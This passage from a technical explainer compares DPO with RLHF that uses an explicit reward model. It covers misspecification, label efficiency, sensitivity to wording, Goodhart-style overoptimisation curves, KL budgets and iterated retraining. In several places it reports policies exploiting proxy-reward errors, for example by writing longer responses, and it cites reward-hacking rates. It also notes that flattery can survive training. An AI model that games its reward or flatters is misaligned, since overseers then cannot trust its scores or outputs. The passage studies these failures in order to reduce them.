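The quantity τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the policy's implicit reward. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the steps are largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

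In the Zuma and Ramaphosa example with τ = 0.1, an implicit reward can represent the 1.5-point difference only if the trained policy gives the Ramaphosa answer over three million times as often, whereas an explicit reward model can represent it without changing any policy.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, is the implicit reward of some policy. DPO therefore loses no expressiveness if the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real network can represent only some distributions, which limits its implicit rewards. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

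*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when that class does not contain the true reward, DPO finds the implicit reward that best predicts the labels, and the result depends on which pairs people compared. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each with probability 1/3. The trained policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising the implicit reward of response 1 therefore lowers that of response 2 by the same amount. The table gives the outcomes for τ = 1 and unlimited labels.

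| Training | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the second row, people prefer response 1 to response 3. The policy can fit that preference only by making the best response rare, so it ends up worse than before training. All the labels are correct, and more of the same kind would not help.

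Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO to fix this problem in DPO. It adds variables to the loss so that the fitted reward is not limited to rewards the policy class can represent. These variables change the reward in directions chosen to bring the policy closer to the RLHF solution. AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

### Which class is misspecified

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare training a policy with and without a separate reward model when either the reward class or the policy class may be misspecified. A policy class is realisable if it contains the best policy for the true objective, and misspecified otherwise. They assume unlimited preference comparisons and perfect optimisation, and judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

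| | Policy class realisable | Policy class misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class realisable** | Both find the best policy | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| **Reward class misspecified** | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win |

If the reward class contains the true objective, RLHF learns it exactly and then finds the best policy in the policy class, which DPO cannot beat. If the reward class does not contain the true objective but the policy class contains the optimal policy, DPO can recover that policy from the labels, while RLHF optimises an incorrect reward.

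A small example adapted from their proofs covers both cases. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the reference policy produces each equally often, and τ is 0.1. Every reward model in the restricted class gives the third response a reward halfway between those of the other two. People are indifferent between the first two responses and prefer each of them to the third 73% of the time. Within the restricted class, raising the first response's reward above the third's puts the second's equally far below it, so the best fit to these preferences gives all three the same reward.

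If the restriction applies only to the policy, DPO stays at the reference policy and earns an average reward of 0.67. RLHF learns the correct rewards, and its policy earns nearly 1 by almost always giving one of the good responses. If the restriction applies only to the reward model, RLHF learns a constant reward and stays at 0.67, while DPO earns nearly 1.

When the reward model class and the policy class are both misspecified but can represent the same reward functions, training with or without a separate reward model produces the same policy. When the classes differ, the larger one does not always lead to a better policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case where a larger reward class fits the labels better, but optimising the new reward moves the restricted policy further in a harmful direction.

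New labels help in some of these cases. Online DPO collects comparisons between responses from the current policy, so the implicit reward fits best on the kinds of responses the policy now produces. It can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward and policy classes are the same and both misspecified. But when only the policy class is misspecified, Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can still do worse than RLHF, even with a sampling method designed to bring it closer to RLHF.

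They tested the four cases with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), which they first fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers. An existing harmlessness scorer served as the gold reward model, and RLHF used it directly in the strong-reward condition. For the weak reward model, they added a linear head to the fine-tuned model and trained only that head and the last block on the dataset's labels for which response was safer. To restrict the policy class, they froze the first half of the network's blocks.

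RLHF beat online DPO when the reward was perfect and the policy was restricted. Online DPO won with the weak reward model, whether the policy was full or restricted. Shi and colleagues attribute its win with the restricted policy to the reward model being too weak. With the perfect reward and the full policy, RLHF gained an advantage as they scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4, because online DPO approximates the RLHF objective less well when rewards are large.

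These results agree with the theory but cover two extremes, and most developers' reward models fall between them. One reward model was perfect by construction, while only a small part of the other's network could be trained. The weaker model also learned from finite data, so its errors combine approximation error with estimation error.

### How many comparisons each route needs

Even when both model classes can represent their targets exactly, learning an implicit reward may take more labels than training a separate reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy assigns a probability to each token before the later ones exist. That probability therefore has to reflect the likely value of what follows, which depends on the reference policy as well as the reward.

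Suppose a response has two words and earns one point if the second word is right, whatever the first word is. After first word A, the reference policy gets the second word right 90% of the time, and after first word B only 10%. An explicit reward model needs to learn only which second word is right. DPO must also learn to change how often the policy chooses each first word, because with τ = 1 the best policy raises the odds of A over B to about 2.2 times their value in the reference policy.

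Shi and colleagues prove that this difference can be large when the true reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only k of d available features. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants, the errors are of the order of

explicit reward: k log d / n
implicit reward: d / n

The error is the average squared mistake in the reward difference between two responses, measured on the training pairs. When only 10 of 1,000 features matter and there are a million comparisons, the formulas give an error of about 0.00007 for the explicit reward and 0.001 for the implicit one, which is about 14 times as large. The implicit reward loses this sparsity because the value of what follows can depend on every feature.

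The proof covers only the case where responses have exactly two tokens, rewards are linear in known features, and the learner already has the correct weights for the second token. The theorem does not directly extend to three or more tokens, though Shi and colleagues expect the same effect there. The lower bound on DPO's error also requires n to be at least on the order of d², which is why the example uses a million comparisons.

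The advantage of training a separate reward model also depends on how that model learns. The rate k log d / n requires a method that directly limits the number of features, which is generally slow to compute. A faster method that penalises large weights guarantees only √(k log d / n), or about 0.008 in the example, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. Whenever n is large enough for the lower bound on DPO to apply, the faster method's guarantee is too weak to prove an advantage.

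Real rewards may also be less sparse than the one in the example. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a good reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of the features in a frozen network. With 1,000 features, the formulas then predict only about a twofold to threefold advantage.

They also tested the two kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, labelled separately for which response was better and which was safer. The explicit reward did better as the number of comparisons fell. This supports the general prediction that explicit rewards need less data, but it does not test the formulas.

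### Is checking easier to learn than producing?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite question of why a separate reward model should help at all, since it learns from the same labels as DPO and cannot add information to them. They prove that training a separate reward model is equivalent to DPO if the reward class contains exactly the rewards that the policy class can represent.

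The proof is easiest to follow without a reference policy, when the implicit reward is the log-probability of a response. Both routes then search the same set of reward functions for the one that makes the labels most probable, so they pick the same function, log π̂(y) for some policy π̂. RLHF next looks for the policy that maximises this reward plus a bonus for randomness, and that policy is π̂. A similar result holds with a reference policy if the policy class contains the best solution.

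In practice, Swamy and colleagues found a gap between the two routes when they trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. They took care to keep the routes alike. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, used the same labels and added only one linear layer. For the two-stage route, they sampled 25 summaries per post, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. Both routes therefore used the same optimiser and settings.

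GPT-4o, acting as judge, consistently preferred summaries from the two-stage route. The reward model could even improve a policy that had already finished DPO on the same human labels. The gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of preference data.

They considered five existing or plausible explanations:

- **Responses from the current policy are more informative.** But the reward model supplied their labels, so they contained no new human judgements.
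- **DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference.** Both routes used the same regularisation, and in earlier work adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.
- **The two-stage route is easier to optimise.** The optimiser was the same. Nearly tripling the number of prompts, which should have made the search easier still, barely helped.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The gain remained when all the training responses came from a single policy.
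- **Reward models generalise better to new responses.** They did, but they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, and this explanation does not say why.

None of these tests rules out a contribution from the factor it examined. Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that checking a response is often simpler than producing one, and that neural networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples. In a maze, for example, a reward model can score a finished route by checking only that it reaches the exit without crossing walls, while a policy has to pick the right direction at every square. RLHF learns the simple function first, which limits reinforcement learning to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, including many that aren't optimal for any simple reward.

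This explanation predicts that the gap will disappear when checking is no easier than producing, and the results of two experiments fit this prediction. For summaries of only two words, the reward model improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the other experiment, the true objective was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Scoring a summary accurately requires the human-written one, and a model that had it could output it directly. The reward model gave no improvement here, even though the policy had not reached its limit, since another round of ordinary DPO improved it slightly.

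These tests make the explanation plausible but do not rule out others. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind. A learned model also does not have access to the human summary of a new post, so the ROUGE-L reward model may have been too inaccurate to help.

### Sensitivity to wording

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge one claim in this explanation, that an implicit reward is less accurate because it has to learn to produce good responses. If that were true, it should do badly wherever good responses are hard to produce. They prove that it can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most exp(δ/τ). With δ = τ = 1, a policy that is right once in a billion attempts can reach that margin by improving only to about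 three in a billion.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. In tests with Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, the implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes on test networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. However, the implicit reward's policy never produced a correct route.

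Razin and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of producing responses does not explain why implicit rewards usually rank responses less accurately than explicit reward models do, but they accept that it may still explain why RLHF produces better policies. Swamy and colleagues use this difficulty to explain both differences, so Razin and colleagues' finding weakens their explanation of accuracy more than their explanation of policy quality.

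Razin and colleagues instead attribute the accuracy gap to implicit reward models depending more on a response's exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, it takes probability away from alternatives such as "Certainly", even though they mean the same thing.

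The effect can be severe. In a controlled experiment, researchers trained both kinds of reward to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four versions of each. Both kinds chose correctly every time on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards still did, but the implicit ones chose correctly only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so training had shifted the implicit rewards for paraphrases in the wrong direction.

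The difference was smaller with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat comparisons from UltraFeedback or on mathematics solutions from RewardMATH.

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
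| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards generalised much better to new wording, but implicit rewards were ten points more accurate when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal. Their conclusions about explicit rewards also held when the score was a language model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response was good, but the researchers did not test judges that write out reasons.

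### Overoptimisation without a reward model

A policy trained with DPO can exploit errors in its implicit reward, just as other policies can exploit errors in a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured this on the same Reddit summarisation task in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in implicit reward. They tried seven values of τ for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

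As the policies moved away from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then declined in quality as the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this problem than the other two methods, and the largest model trained with it declined little or not at all.

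The smaller models' implicit rewards also depended more strongly on length. Correcting for length changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation, so the policies also exploited other features.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem partly to responses that nobody compared. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. Two labellers compare the first two and disagree about which is better, and nobody judges the third. DPO's loss depends only on the first two responses and is lowest when they are equally likely. A policy that gives the third response 98% of the time and each of the others 1% therefore has the same loss as the reference policy.

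A separate reward model also has no labels for the third response and may overrate it. But RLHF's KL penalty applies to that policy, which is about 0.99 nats from the reference, so RLHF would choose it only if the reward model scored the third response highly enough to outweigh the penalty. In DPO, τ scales the implicit reward of the responses in the data, but the loss doesn't directly penalise moving probability to other responses. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

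The usual training statistics were poor predictors of how well the policy would perform. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had little or no correlation with the policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Razin and colleagues' accuracy figures are therefore useful for judging a policy as a scorer, but much less so for predicting the quality of its own responses.

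### A decision rule

A separate reward model is the better default when responses are long, when checking them is easier than writing them, and when the policy is likely to phrase good answers in ways the labels do not cover. DPO is the better starting point when responses are very short, when repeated sampling would take too much compute, or when the reward model would have to be much more restricted than the policy. A small reward model can still be flexible enough, since Swamy and colleagues found that one much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

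A trial can check that choice before anyone pays for reinforcement learning:

1. Train a DPO policy and an explicit reward model from the same checkpoint on the same labels. Save several versions of the policy during the first pass through the data, and let people choose the best by comparing its responses with those of the reference policy.
2. Draw a batch of new responses to each test prompt from that policy. Select one with the explicit reward and one with the implicit reward.
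3. Have people compare the two selected responses without knowing which reward chose them. If they clearly prefer the explicit model's choices, optimise the policy further against that model. If they do not, keep the DPO policy or collect fresh comparisons of its responses.

Swamy and colleagues ran a similar selection test with GPT-4o as the judge. Selecting with explicit rewards produced better summaries than selecting with implicit ones, and the advantage became clearer as the number of candidates grew.

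The rule can fail when reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than selecting from a small batch did, or when the policy is used on a new kind of task. For example, a trial on chat prompts would have favoured the explicit rewards of Razin and colleagues, but these did worse on mathematics and code. The test prompts therefore need to include every important kind of task.

The trial also doesn't reveal errors that both routes share. If the labels favour flattering answers and the people in step 3 like flattery too, either reward can win the trial and still train a model that flatters. Neither route can represent group preferences that form a cycle, because DPO's loss relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption as an ordinary reward model.

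## Choosing model size, amount of data and how far to optimise

Developers who train a separate reward model must decide how large to make it, how many comparisons to collect and when to stop optimising against it. These decisions depend on each other, because developers can optimise further against a more accurate reward model before the true objective starts to fall. Gao and colleagues measured this dependence in 2022 with small GPT-3 models. Their numbers are dated, but later experiments still copy their design.

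### A gold reward model in place of people

Finding the point at which the true objective starts to fall takes a great many ratings, since the differences are small and every amount of optimisation needs its own measurement. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by letting a gold reward model decide which responses were good. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The experiment had four steps:

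1. A GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs and always preferred the response to which it gave the higher score. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the other 90,000 pairs.
4. The researchers optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

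The gold scores are shifted and scaled so that the reference policy's average score is zero and the standard deviation of the gold scores is one. A gold score of 1 therefore means an improvement of one standard deviation over the reference policy's average.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest of 10 answers, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the same proxy gave its highest score, 0.90, to one about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the gold model scored at −0.34.

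### Where the gold score peaks

Two simple formulas fitted the average gold score R. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The positive numbers α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and its prediction was accurate. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support because they chose its form after collecting the data. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training.

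The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n:

1. The slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β).
2. The KL divergence at the peak is therefore α²/(4β²).
3. Putting this d back into the formula gives a peak gold score of α²/(4β).

The gold score peaks at a distance of α/(2β), which one caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score. For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score at distance d is α − β log d − β, so the peak is instead at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is βd.

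As an invented example, let α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. The true reward then peaks at d = 2 (4 nats) for best-of-n and at d = e² (about 55 nats) for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
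| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.48 |
| 403 | out of reach | – | 0.00 |

In the example, as in the experiments, reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement but reaches a higher peak. Each update in reinforcement learning builds on the last, and without a penalty the KL divergence in the experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. A safe KL limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

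Both curves are fairly flat near the top. Under the formulas, a developer who stops at half the peak's KL divergence gets 91% of the maximum gain with best-of-n and 95% with reinforcement learning, whatever the coefficients. In the example, best-of-n would then need 19 samples instead of 147. Since nobody knows exactly where the peak is, it makes sense to stop early.

Developers can estimate the peak for best-of-n from a modest number of ratings, because R/d = α − β × d is a straight line in d. Suppose the measured gain is 0.64 with 4 samples and 0.90 with 16. The line through these points puts the peak at about 160 samples. If the second gain were 0.93, the estimate would be about 610, so two points are too few. Even with a good fit, it is safer to use the estimate to stop early than to justify optimising far beyond the measurements.

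### How size and data change the curve

Gao and colleagues interpreted α and β as the effects of different kinds of error. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d. If random noise were the only problem, the regression identity implies that the gold score would also grow in proportion to d, but with a smaller slope. They therefore attributed the difference between the proxy's slope and α to noise (regressional Goodhart), and β mostly to errors far from the training data (extremal Goodhart). This interpretation fits the curves, but they did not test it by varying the two kinds of error separately.

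β fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters in the proxy doubled. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size. On the paper's interpretation, larger reward models were more robust far from the training data but lost just as much to noise. In the invented best-of-n example, reducing β by a fifth would move the peak from 4 to 6.25 nats and raise its height from 1.00 to 1.25.

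More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the pattern in the coefficients was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to this experiment.

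Collecting more data helped much more than repeating the same data. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times gave the same gold score as training on them once, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a much higher score. The held-out loss was 0.686 after one pass, 0.684 after four and 0.655 with the larger dataset, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

The researchers also suspected that two reward models with equal held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this, but only in models from one family trained on the same kind of data. If this is true, developers can use held-out loss to choose between a larger model and more labels.

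Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison included only these two policy sizes.

Other experiments give conflicting results on policy size. In the simulations of Pan and colleagues, larger policies often exploited hand-written proxies more. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite trend on safety questions about images, where the rate of reward hacking was 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters and 18.3% for one with 32 billion. A better-designed reward reduced the larger model's rate further, to 11.9%. A larger pretrained policy may behave better at the start of training, but it can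 also find exploits that a smaller one would miss. Developers who enlarge the policy should therefore measure the peak again.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that in their setting the usual KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle at a smaller KL divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. It also raised the proxy score at each divergence, which widened the gap, so they left it out of their other experiments. They warned that the result could be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also restrains each update even without the penalty.

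If this result holds for a given setup, developers can train without a penalty, save versions of the policy and pick one from before the peak. A penalty is more useful when nobody can measure the peak, or when training would otherwise collapse. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, treats the penalty as a way to stabilise training that collapses early.

With a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a KL penalty alone, training stayed stable for only about 350 steps. Averaging the loss over whole responses and squeezing the rewards into a fixed range extended this to 950. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, and the policy scored 91.0 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 90.0 when the developers used them all. The two tests started from different policies, so the size of the reward model may not explain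 the whole difference in stability.

Best-of-n can also be stopped early by using fewer samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the number of samples beyond which the true reward falls. It also tests a softer rule that picks one of the n responses at random, with higher probabilities for higher proxy scores. With the right amount of randomness, this rule reached the peak reward and avoided the decline. But finding the right amount of randomness, or the right n, requires some ratings on the true objective.

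### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is below log M, more optimisation helps and more data does not. Once K exceeds log M, only more data helps.

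The theory assumes a large collection of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses which M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards. The reference policy also chooses responses independently of their rewards, so it gets the average reward.

One half of the upper bound concerns the KL budget:

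1. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^quantity under the old one.
2. Apply this to t times the chosen response's reward above the average, for any positive t. Because the rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2.
3. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

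The other half concerns the data:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM suit the prompt on average.
2. Nobody has compared the remaining responses, so choosing one of them yields no gain on average.
3. The policy therefore cannot do better, on average, than choosing the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt.
4. A calculation like the one above, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

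Both limits apply at once, so

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair to learn their full ranking. The policy then samples at most e^K of the responses that suit the prompt and returns the highest-ranked one. For a fixed p and large budgets, this method comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. It also works when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, if the developer ranks responses by how often they win.

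The KL half explains why the gold score in the earlier experiments rose in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. It also limits how large α can be for any reward model in best-of-n. If gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, α cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41.

### Setting a KL budget from the data

Aouad and colleagues conclude from the bound that K should grow like log(pM), where p represents how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, log(pM) is 6.9 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 2,700 samples. With p = 0.1, it is 9.2 nats, or about 27,000 samples. Developers do not know p, so they cannot use the rule to set the first budget. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. Ten times as many comparisons justify 2.3 more nats whatever p is, which in best-of-n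 means about ten times as many samples.

They warn that a budget that grows faster risks overoptimisation. The proof alone does not show this, because the reward model it constructs makes the best possible use of the data, so optimising further against it would be useless but harmless. The harm comes from errors in real reward models, which the theory leaves out. The rule also does not apply directly to the KL divergence of a reinforcement learning run, which may include many changes that have no effect on reward.

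The theory also assumes that comparing some responses reveals nothing about any others. The experiment tests the opposite case, in which reward models judge responses to prompts they have never seen. A good fit therefore supports the formula as a description but does not confirm the explanation behind it.

In the experiment, the gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers collected 300 comparisons for each of up to 1,000 prompts, so M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They tested every proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached. They repeated the measurement with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

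They then fitted straight lines to ten versions of each proxy, trained on different amounts of data. The table shows the results for best-of-n. R² is the share of the variation that a line explains.

| Proxy and labels | R² with √log M | R² with log M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 |

In the noisy condition, random errors reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy without noise, √M reached only 0.803 and M only 0.571, so the data clearly rule out growth that fast. They distinguish √log M from log M much less clearly. In paired tests without noise, √log M fitted the two larger proxies better, but there was no significant difference for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

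Within the tested range, the choice between √log M and log M hardly matters for planning. Under √log M, the first 10,300 or so comparisons give half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Under log M, it takes about 13,400. Going on to 3 million comparisons would add another 30% of that improvement under √log M, or 37% under log M.

The theoretical bound is even more discouraging. To double the limit set by the data, a developer would have to raise pM to roughly the fourth power, for example from 1,000 relevant comparisons to around a trillion.

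These figures describe the effect of adding more data of the same kind. Aouad and colleagues always added new prompts together with new comparisons, so the fits don't show what happens when developers label more responses to the same prompts. They also don't cover comparisons chosen to expose a particular error, which may be far more useful than the same number of ordinary comparisons. Once a dataset has tens of thousands of comparisons, it is therefore usually better to label comparisons that target known weaknesses or use the current policy's responses than to add more of the same kind.

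### When a larger reward model helps

Gao and colleagues found steady benefits from larger proxies, but Swamy and colleagues found little or no relationship between a reward model's size and the quality of the summaries it selected in best-of-n. Even a reward model much larger than the policy brought no visible improvement. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Gao and colleagues | Swamy and colleagues |
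|---|---|---|
| Reward model parameters | 3 million to 3 billion | 1.4 to 6.9 billion |
| Source of labels | Gold model, without random errors | People |
| Judge of the results | The same gold model | GPT-4o |
| Task | Instructions of many kinds | Short summaries of Reddit posts |
| Optimisation | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |

The range of sizes could explain much of the disagreement. If β falls with the logarithm of size, a fivefold increase changes β less than a quarter as much as a thousandfold increase. An effect that small could easily go undetected in GPT-4o's judgements on 600 prompts. Scoring a short summary may also be easy enough that 1.4 billion parameters are sufficient.

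The benefit of a lower β also depends on the amount of optimisation, because β has little effect near the start of the curve. In the invented best-of-n example, reducing β by a fifth raises the gain by 12% with 25 samples but by 60% with 22,000. A larger reward model may therefore give no benefit to a developer who only picks the best of a few responses, but it may help a lot when training a policy for thousands of updates.

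Recent results from reinforcement learning fit this pattern. *Nemotron-Cascade* compares reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters trained on the same preference data. The largest produced the best policy on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for style. The policy trained against the smallest raised its scores largely by writing longer responses, and its Arena-Hard result dropped substantially once the adjustment removed the advantage of length. The policy trained against the largest was also about 3% more accurate on a mathematics competition, but the choice of reward model made almost no difference to coding. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) likewise reports that, on open-ended questions, each larger grader from 7 to 72 billion parameters produced a better policy. Training with even the smallest grader improved on the original model.

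Size does not make up for other differences between reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight public reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of responses in which one is good and the other exploits a common weakness. Each model preferred the good response between 68% and 84% of the time on average, but handled at least one kind of exploit badly. The model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most kinds of exploit than models with 3 and 8 billion from another family. The two families also differ in training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

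A sensible test is to train reward models of two sizes from one model family on the same comparisons, then optimise a policy against each as far as planned for the final system. If people see no difference between the resulting policies, the smaller reward model is the better choice because it scores more responses with the same compute.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Developers can also stop before the peak, collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose k rounds together cover a distance d, and each new reward model has the same α and β as the first. Each round then covers d/k, and the gains add up to

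k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds β × d × log k to the gold score. It leaves the α term unchanged, so it reduces the errors that appear far from the training data but not the loss caused by ordinary noise. With the invented coefficients for reinforcement learning and a distance of e², four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.48 to 3.53.

The formula is optimistic because, if developers chose the best distance for each number of rounds k, the predicted gain would grow in proportion to k without limit. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when there are too many rounds, and left testing it to others.

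Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 and 160 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the gold score rose. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

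Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons also did much better than a single round with the same amount of training data, so the fresh responses must have helped by themselves. With a single round, the gold score fell below its starting level beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed above that level even at high divergences.

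The policy's starting point in each round made a large difference. Restarting from the original reference policy every time was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round carried over the damage from that round and often failed to recover, partly because their responses had become less varied. The formula assumes that distances add up as the policy continues from round to round, so it describes a less reliable procedure than restarting. Restarting gives up some progress that continued training might have made, but Wolf and colleagues found that blending the old and new policies recovered only part of what was lost to overoptimisation.

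The models were very small, and real comparisons are slower and noisier than a gold model's. Still, the results suggest planning for two or three rounds, keeping all the old data and restarting the policy each time. A developer with a fixed labelling budget should save part of it for later rounds.
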